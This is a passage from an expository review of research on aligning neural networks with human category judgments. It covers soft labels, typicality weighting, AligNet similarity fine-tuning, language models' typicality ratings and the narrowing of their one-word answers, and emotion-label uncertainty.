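Any method that discourages overconfidence might have similar effects. To test this, Peterson and colleagues first trained networks on 50,000 photographs with ordinary labels, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) in several ways. One alternative, called mixup, uses no human judgments beyond the ordinary labels. It blends two photographs, for example 60% of one and 40% of the other, and blends their labels in the same proportions. These are the errors for DenseNet, where lower is better:

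| Labels used in fine-tuning | Against people's choices | Against ordinary labels | New photographs, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| One average soft label per category | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| A soft label for each photograph | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| One person's answer, drawn afresh each time | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Networks trained on labels for individual photographs matched people better than those trained on category averages, so knowing which cats look like dogs helps more than knowing only that some do. But mixup produced most of DenseNet's improvement without this information. It helped VGG much less, lowering the error against people's choices from 0.54 to 0.47, while individual soft labels lowered it to 0.34. The human labels slightly raised DenseNet's error against the ordinary labels of held-out photographs,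 as one would expect of a less confident network, but Peterson and colleagues report no loss of accuracy.

They also attacked the networks by changing each photograph's pixels slightly in the direction that increased the error. After the simpler of two attacks, networks fine-tuned on soft labels were more accurate than those fine-tuned on ordinary labels in five of eight cases, averaging 24.5% against 20.8%. Their error was about half as large in most cases. The stronger attack, which repeats such changes many times, reduced accuracy to 1% with soft labels and 0% with ordinary ones. Soft labels therefore made the networks less confident in their wrong answers but gave little protection against the stronger attack.

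### What the labels cost

Participants in CIFAR-10H received $1.50 each for classifying 200 photographs, or about $3,900 in total for 10,000 photographs. At that rate, soft labels for ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would cost roughly $490,000, even if choosing among its 1,000 categories were as easy as choosing among ten. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the photographs accounted for most of the disagreement, so collecting extra answers only for ambiguous photographs could be much cheaper. Projects that already ask several people to label each picture could simply keep all the answers.

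Similarity judgments are harder to collect because there are so many possible comparisons. *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) describes the collection that Born and colleagues later used to study context. It covers 50,000 photographs, and its first full version contains 384,277 judgments from 5,572 people. Fifty judgments took ten minutes, so at the stated pay of about $8 an hour, the full set cost roughly $10,000. Nine photographs picked at random would usually show unrelated things, so Roads and Love used a statistical model to choose the comparisons they expected to learn most from.

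### Giving some examples more weight

Graded information can also determine how much each training example counts, while its label stays all-or-nothing. In *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016) fine-tuned AlexNet on 16,153 photographs in six categories, including cars, chairs and boats. They multiplied each photograph's error by a weight that depended on its typicality. A program estimated typicality from the photograph's visual features rather than from human ratings.

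The table shows some of the results after ten passes through the training photographs.

| Photographs given more weight | Accuracy on atypical objects | Accuracy on typical objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 83.5% |
| A random selection | 66.5% | 83.8% |
| Typical-looking | 68.6% | 79.9% |
| Atypical-looking | 70.6% | 84.1% |
| Typical of their own category | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Atypical of their own category | 68.5% | 83.4% |
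| Both extremes | 71.5% | 83.5% |
| Memorable | 68.3% | 84.0% |

Saleh and colleagues conclude that emphasising both very typical and very atypical examples works best. This makes some sense, because typical examples show what a category is like and atypical ones show how far its members can vary. But it is unclear from the evidence which kind is more useful. Atypical examples helped more when the program judged how typical a picture looked in general, while typical examples helped more when it judged typicality separately for each category. Weighting photographs by how memorable they were helped almost as much as weighting them by general typicality, so some of the gain may have little to do with typicality.

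### AligNet

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the similarity between pictures, which soft labels for categories don't directly capture. Born and colleagues' human-aligned networks also used their method, AligNet. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper's publication in *Nature* in November 2025.

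The method starts with SigLIP, a large network trained on captioned pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted its embeddings to predict 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. The adjustment replaces each embedding $x$ with $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a vector. A penalty on large distortions helps preserve which pictures were close neighbours.

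Each choice records only one person's answer, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how people's answers to each problem would split. They then adjusted the network to match these estimates. The adjusted network, called the teacher, chose the same picture as people 61.7% of the time, up from 44.2% before the adjustment. The noise ceiling was 66.7%.

The researchers then used the teacher to generate similarity judgments for ImageNet photographs. They clustered the photographs by their adjusted embeddings and drew ten million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each set, they used the teacher's similarities to calculate the probability that each pair was the most alike.

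Finally, the researchers fine-tuned other networks, called students, to reproduce these probabilities. For each set of three, training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. A penalty also kept the student's parameters close to their original values.

Suppose the teacher assigns a similarity of 2 to a lizard and a dog, 1 to the lizard and a fern, and 0 to the dog and the fern. A softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A student that swaps the lizard's two similarities, perhaps because the lizard and the fern are both green, has probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The divergence is about 0.42, and training reduces it by making the lizard more similar to the dog and less similar to the fern. Muttenthaler and colleagues found a case like this in a real network, which placed lizards near some plants and fruits before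 fine-tuning and near other animals afterwards.

A newer way to use soft labels is to fit the teacher model to proportions of choices instead of single choices. This method matched people's odd-one-out choices, disagreement and response times at least as well as an earlier method that used single choices.

### Results at three levels

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. Each problem showed three pictures, either from three different categories, all from one category, or two from one category and one from another. The table gives the range of scores for seven students. The middle column of scores is for students taught the same way by a teacher without the human adjustment.

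| Pictures | Original networks | Unadjusted teacher | AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 35.5–57.4% | 49.4–58.8% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| One category | 40.8–62.9% | 55.3–59.8% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | 88.5–93.2% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

Human judgments made the largest difference for comparisons across three categories. Within a category, much of the gain for the weaker networks came from the teacher's original similarities. The score of the largest network trained on category labels rose from 40.8% to 57.5% with the unadjusted teacher and to 59.5% with AligNet. DINOv1, which already had the best score within a category, didn't improve.

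Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that accepts text and images, scored 61.3%, 61.3% and 89.9% when the researchers asked it directly. AligNet's clearest advantage over Gemini was also on pictures from three categories.

### How a model can beat human agreement

The students' scores exceed agreement between people in two rows of the table because the researchers scored people and models differently. Five people judged each problem. The researchers compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other four, but compared each model's answer with the majority answer of all five.

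If three of five people choose the canoe, one the dog and one the cart, only the three who chose the canoe match the most common answer among the others. Agreement between people is therefore 60% for that problem, but a model that chooses the canoe scores 100%. A model that has learned typical answers can easily beat the average individual, whose answers include personal opinions and careless mistakes.

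A model can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose 70% of the population would choose one picture and 30% another. An ideal model would always choose the more popular picture, and would match the majority of five randomly chosen people 84% of the time. One person would match the majority of four others only 61% of the time, if ties were broken at random. AligNet's 68.6% for pictures from three categories could therefore exceed human agreement and still leave considerable room for improvement. The scores within a category are even less impressive, because they fall below human agreement although the models have an easier target.

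Odd-one-out accuracy also measures only how often a network picks the most popular answer. To test whether networks reflect the spread of people's answers, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the networks' uncertainty with people's response times, which tend to be longer for problems that divide people. For pictures from three categories, the correlations were at most 0.18 for the original networks and about 0.4 or more after training with AligNet. This is good evidence that the trained networks became uncertain about problems people find hard, but it doesn't show that their probabilities match the proportions of people's answers.

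### Gains and costs in other tasks

Fine-tuning on human-like similarities also made the students more useful for other tasks. In one test, a simple classifier learned from a student's embeddings and one labelled picture per category, and AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and picture collection. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify. Fine-tuning helped, too, when the training and test pictures showed different members of a category, such as different breeds of dog.

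Much of the gain from single examples came from learning from a strong teacher, since students of the unadjusted teacher improved almost as much. Adjusting the teacher to human judgments added a smaller but statistically significant gain. But accuracy fell in some of the 40 combinations, and the SigLIP students became slightly worse at recognising corrupted pictures and artistic renderings. For SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger network, the effect on robustness was negligible or harmful.

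Fine-tuning directly on the 4.7 million human choices worked much worse than AligNet. In almost all cases, it made the network less accurate at learning from a single example than it had been before fine-tuning. The resulting networks also predicted the human choices less well than AligNet's did, apparently because they had fitted accidental details of the 1,854 photographs. The teacher's judgments covered far more pictures, which is partly why they were more useful for fine-tuning than the human judgments they were based on.

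Human-like similarity doesn't guarantee good object recognition. A network that learned only from AligNet's judgments, with no earlier training, predicted human odd-one-out choices almost as well as the other students. But it identified about 27% of ImageNet photographs after seeing one example per category, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

### Similarity is not yet typicality

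AligNet's training used odd-one-out judgments, so other kinds of judgment are a better test of whether the networks now represent similarity as people do. In two older studies, people arranged pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths collected similarity ratings. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations with both kinds of judgment.

| Human judgments | Original networks | AligNet |
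|---|---|---|
| Arrangements, first study | 0.04–0.49 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Arrangements, second study | 0.05–0.46 | 0.66–0.67 |
| Ratings of mixed objects | 0.09–0.48 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Ratings within a category (mean of five) | 0.22–0.47 | 0.45–0.52 |

This is strong evidence that alignment carries over from one measure of similarity to another, particularly for comparisons between different kinds of object. It carries over less well to comparisons within a category. The match improved for animals and automobiles, but AligNet had no apparent advantage for fruits, vegetables and furniture. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the original human choices included fewer of these objects. Alignment also had little effect on how the networks' early layers compared small, distorted image patches.

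One experiment did find a large difference within categories. The researchers selected 200 pairs of photographs, each pair from a single category such as golf carts or red pandas, for which the similarity scores of the adjusted and unadjusted teachers' students differed most. Forty-nine people rated how similar the photographs in each pair were in meaning, ignoring superficial appearance. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet student's scores and at −0.12 with the other student's. But the researchers chose the pairs to exaggerate the difference between the students, so 0.64 is a poor guide to how well AligNet would do on ordinary pairs.

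None of these tests used typicality ratings. AligNet could still have improved the networks' typicality gradients, because typical members of a category tend to lie near its centre in a space built from human similarity judgments. However, each set of three training photographs included one from another cluster, and fine-tuning mostly moved members of the same category closer together. That could help a network separate birds from fish without bringing its ranking of robins and penguins closer to people's. Researchers could check by measuring each photograph's distance from its category's average before and after fine-tuning, and comparing the rankings with human ratings such as those Lake and colleagues collected. Born and colleagues added a context-sensitive step to AligNet networks, but they also tested it only on similarity choices.

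## What deployed language models answer when asked about categories

Anyone can ask a chatbot about categories in plain words, without choosing a layer or turning an embedding into a typicality score. They can ask for a rating ("How typical a tree is an oak?") or an example ("Name a tree"). People's typicality ratings correlate only moderately with how often they name each member, so a model could give human-like answers to one kind of question but not the other.

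### How typical is this?

GPT-4 gave good typicality ratings soon after its release in March 2023. In *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) showed it 1,000 short descriptions of books, half of them mysteries. They asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how typical each book was of the mystery genre, and compared its ratings with the average ratings of about ten people per book. They repeated the test for romance. The table gives the correlations with people's ratings for GPT-4 and some older methods.

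| Method | Mystery: all books | Mysteries only | Romance: all books | Romances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratings | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5's ratings | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| A GPT-3 model's ratings | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.27 | −0.09 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on 680,000 texts | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI embeddings, cosine similarity to a prototype | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

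The correlation of 0.90 partly reflects GPT-4's ability to tell mysteries from other books. The 0.69 among mysteries alone is a better measure of its typicality gradient, although some drop is inevitable because mysteries differ less from one another than from other books. GPT-4 also rated 900 tweets by members of Congress for how typical they were of each party, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.85 for the Democrats and 0.78 for the Republicans. The tweets were newer than GPT-4's training data, so it is very unlikely to have been trained on them.

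*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other. The study used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians in three tasks: listing features, choosing which of two things is more like a third, and rating the similarity of pairs. The researchers turned each task's answers into a map of the 30 items, with similar items close together. The human maps agreed well, with distances in one explaining between 72% and 96% of the variation in another, even though the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other judgments from Americans. For GPT-3, the map based on similarity ratings explained less than half of the variation in either of the other two maps.

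Suresh and colleagues suggest that such a model may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers. The evidence for this is weak. Ten people rated each pair, but GPT-3 apparently rated each only once, so its ratings were probably noisier. GPT-3's feature-based map also explained 89% of the variation in people's feature-based map. A GPT-3 model's ratings of books were useless too, so the problem may have been with rating scales rather than concepts.

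*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman found correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 between ChatGPT's typicality ratings and people's in 2024. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) extended such tests to five languages in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*. They told GPT-4o-mini to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country and had it rate the members of eight categories from 1 to 10. They ranked the items by the average of ten ratings each and compared this ranking with how often people in that country had named each item. The table gives the average Spearman correlations and an outside estimate of each language's share of GPT-4o's training text.

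| Language | People who supplied the norms | Share of training text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 200 students | 2.9% | 0.74 |
| English (US) | 246 adults | 28% | 0.69 |
| German | 20 people | 1.8% | 0.46 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 284 students | 2.8% | 0.44 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | over 300 children | 2.3% | 0.17 |

The amount of training text doesn't explain these results, since French and Spanish have almost the same share. Differences in who supplied the norms explain more. The Portuguese norms came from children as young as three, whose answers a model playing a 35-year-old shouldn't be expected to match, and the German norms came from only 20 people, too few for precise frequencies.

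Correlations also varied by category. They were high for animals in every language except Portuguese, and mostly high for sports, but generally low for professions, vegetables and vehicles. Low correlations are partly expected because Gupta and colleagues compared ratings with naming frequencies. Uyeda and Mandler found an average correlation of only 0.55 between the two in people, so 0.69 and 0.74 are surprisingly high. GPT-4o-mini's ratings may partly reflect how readily a word comes to mind.

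When the prompts were in German or Spanish, the model's ratings correlated at more than 0.58 with the American norms, higher than with the norms of the country it was supposed to represent. That could mean it applies an American typicality gradient everywhere. But the comparisons between countries used only items in all five sets of norms, typically about ten per category instead of about 49, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

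Researchers don't seem to have published typicality ratings of category members by 2026 models, but they have asked models related questions. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had models rate how likely a member of a category is to have a certain feature, and how likely something with that feature is to belong to the category. Rosch and Mervis explained typicality by much the same two factors. Individual models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. Judging whether events are typical seems harder. *Hey, guess what* (2026) measured agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning exceeded 0.4 for both typical and atypical events.

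In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), language models rated abstract concepts on 14 dimensions. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89. But when the models listed a concept's properties freely, they didn't draw on those dimensions the way people do.

### Name one

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 short prompts, repeating each prompt eight times in separate conversations. Almost all the prompts had the form "Name a tree", with an instruction to reply in one word. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of answers across all models. Hammer made up 95% of the answers for tools, rose 92% for flowers, and carrot 92% for vegetables. Even when the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

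For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the norms that Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004, which record what each person named first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20.

| Answer | Models | People's first responses |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
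| United States, for a country | 0.2% | 66% |
| Doctor, for an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| Most common answer, mean of 20 categories | 69% | 36% |

Parikh warns that this isn't a matched experiment. The people listed as many members as they could, while the models gave only one. The 20 categories also favour those with one obvious answer, since the median share of the top answer across all 96 was 58%. The wording differed for six categories, so Parikh used a rerun of 44 models with the original wording. Wording can change the answers a great deal. For example, diamond made up 30% of the answers for "a gemstone" but 88% for "a precious stone". The people were American undergraduates from about 2004, and Parikh thinks a broader population would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

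Individual results also require careful interpretation. A model may leave out tomatoes because they are botanically fruits, but that can't explain why oranges are missing. People named the United States because they lived there, a reason that doesn't apply to a model.

A more basic objection is that each person answered once, while each model answered eight times. A model that always says "oak" may be no stranger than a person who does. Parikh therefore also counted one vote per model, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then took 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's. So besides repeating their own answers, the models agree with one another far more than people do.

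The models also agree on second choices. When asked for a condiment other than ketchup, they answered mustard 91% of the time. In an earlier version of the census, 44 models asked for "an unusual fruit" answered durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. The instruction to answer in one word doesn't seem to cause this agreement, because oak led just as strongly when Parikh removed the instruction.

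To compare models, Parikh gave each answer a score of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is roughly its share of the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of them scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3. Average scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Newer models were not consistently more conventional once Parikh took their size class into account. Reasoning had a clearer effect. Of 25 models that let users turn it off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

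Word frequency explains little of the concentration in the models' answers. Of the words given for each category, the one most common in general use was the models' top answer in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but made up only 4 of 828 answers for a vegetable. If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of a category's answers instead of 63%. The correlation between how common a word is and how often models gave it averaged 0.30, close to the 0.32 that Uyeda and Mandler found for people.

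### The right order and the wrong spread

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people who rate chatbots' answers. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences between answers. If raters like familiar text, a familiar answer earns a bonus over an equally good but less familiar one. The reward for answer $y$ is then

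$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before preference training, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Preference training also includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving too far from the original probabilities. When several answers are equally good, as all trees are in reply to "Name a tree", the best policy under this reward is

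$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which raises the share of the leading answer without changing the order of the answers. In the invented example below, the original probabilities match people's answers exactly. The last row gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

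| Tree | Original ($\gamma = 1$) | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.906 |
| Maple | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.091 |
| Pine | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| Willow | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00001 |
| Divergence from people | 0 | 0.08 | 1.73 |

All three columns have a Spearman correlation of 1 with people's order. A typicality test based only on order would therefore give the last column a perfect score, even though a user would almost never get "willow" as an answer. Sharpening also magnifies small errors. If a model initially gave apple 30% and orange 29%, a $\gamma$ of 50 would make apple more than five times as likely as orange. Something like this may have happened in the census, where models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories with complete data.

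There is good evidence that raters have this bias. *Verbalized Sampling* examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that raters still tended to consider the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model measured predictability. Whether the bias causes most of the narrowing is a separate question. Parikh tested open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows how often each copy gave the answer that was most common among the 105 models.

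| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After preference training | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

The largest step comes with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Part of this step is learning to answer questions, because a model trained only to predict text may continue the prompt in some other way. Parikh therefore looked at the probabilities these early models assigned to the 105 models' most popular answers, about six per category. The early models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but made the most popular answer more dominant, raising its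 average share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

The raters' bias could still enter at this stage if the example answers came from chatbots that had already gone through preference training. But Parikh's results are evidence against preference training as the main direct cause in these three models.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a larger role for supervised fine-tuning. They asked models to produce answers in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated and actual proportions. In OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.24 to 0.32 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.41 with preference training, so the two stages added about the same amount of error. A Mistral model that had no preference training of this kind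 also got much worse at the task. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning can make answers either less or more varied, depending on the model and the data. Raters' preference for familiar answers is probably one of several causes.

Jang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o estimated the spread of people's answers more accurately than it reproduced it. They had the model answer 100 survey questions in the roles of 100 different Americans, and its answers missed the real proportions by 0.46 on average. When they asked it to estimate the proportions directly, the error fell to 0.22. Giving a typicality rating is more like the second task, because the model can report a degree. When asked to "name a tree", it has to pick one, and it gives nearly the same answer every time. *Verbalized Sampling* uses this difference by asking for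 several answers with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

### Disagreement about emotions

People disagree about which emotions a text expresses, much as they disagree about whether bookends are furniture. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are less consistent when labelling texts that people disagree about. Three to five people had labelled each of 2,000 Reddit comments with one or more of 27 emotions or "neutral". Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled every comment 40 times.

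For each comment, the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of label $k$. If everyone chooses "annoyance", the entropy is 0; if half choose "annoyance" and half "amusement", it is 1. The models' entropies had Spearman correlations of only 0.20 to 0.24 with people's. A much smaller network, RoBERTa, reached 0.47 after fine-tuning on human labels from the same collection.

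With so few people per comment, the human entropies are very rough, so even a perfect model's correlation with them would be well below 1. RoBERTa reached a correlation of 0.47, but this may be inflated because some of the 2,000 comments could have been in its training data. The models did better at recognising particular emotions. Across comments, the correlation between how often a model chose "gratitude" and how often people did was 0.63 to 0.76, but for "realization" it was at most 0.18. People usually express gratitude with words such as "thanks", whereas a reader has to infer realization from the context.

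### Broader and narrower names

A model that names something in a picture also has to choose how specific to be. People usually choose a basic-level name, such as "chair". Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025, *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*) showed two open models 28,250 photographs from 565 basic-level categories and asked for a description "in minimal words". Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic-level name 60% of the time and Molmo 52%. Both used it somewhat more for living things than for nonliving ones. When the prompt told them to answer as experts, the figures fell to 54% and 49%, consistent with research showing that human experts prefer more specific names.

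The preference is plausible, but the method can't establish it. A program only checked whether each description contained the category's name, so a description that didn't could have contained a broader name, a narrower one, a synonym or a mistake. The expert prompt also made the models state their profession first, which used part of a 30-token limit, so some descriptions may have been cut off before the name.

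Pedrotti and colleagues studied concepts below the basic level by having 365 Italian speakers list kinds of dog, fir, glass and so on for 187 categories. They gave eight open models the same task and, for each category, compared a model's top five examples with the five that came most readily to people. The best model, Mistral's NeMo, matched 24% of them. It did better on dogs, naming the Labrador, German shepherd and golden retriever as people did, but it listed the beagle and Siberian husky instead of the dachshund and chihuahua. Models also listed kinds that don't exist, such as a "red California fir".

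In another test, the models had to recognise which of two examples people think of more readily. Each model compared two sentences of the form "A shot glass is a type of glass", and the one it assigned the higher probability counted as its choice. Llama 3.1 70B scored 73% on categories for which people had named few examples, but only 61% on those for which they had named many. Guessing would score 50%, so even the better figure is modest, though these models are small or old by current standards. The models did better when people thought of one example much more readily than the other, and had trouble ordering examples that people find about equally familiar.
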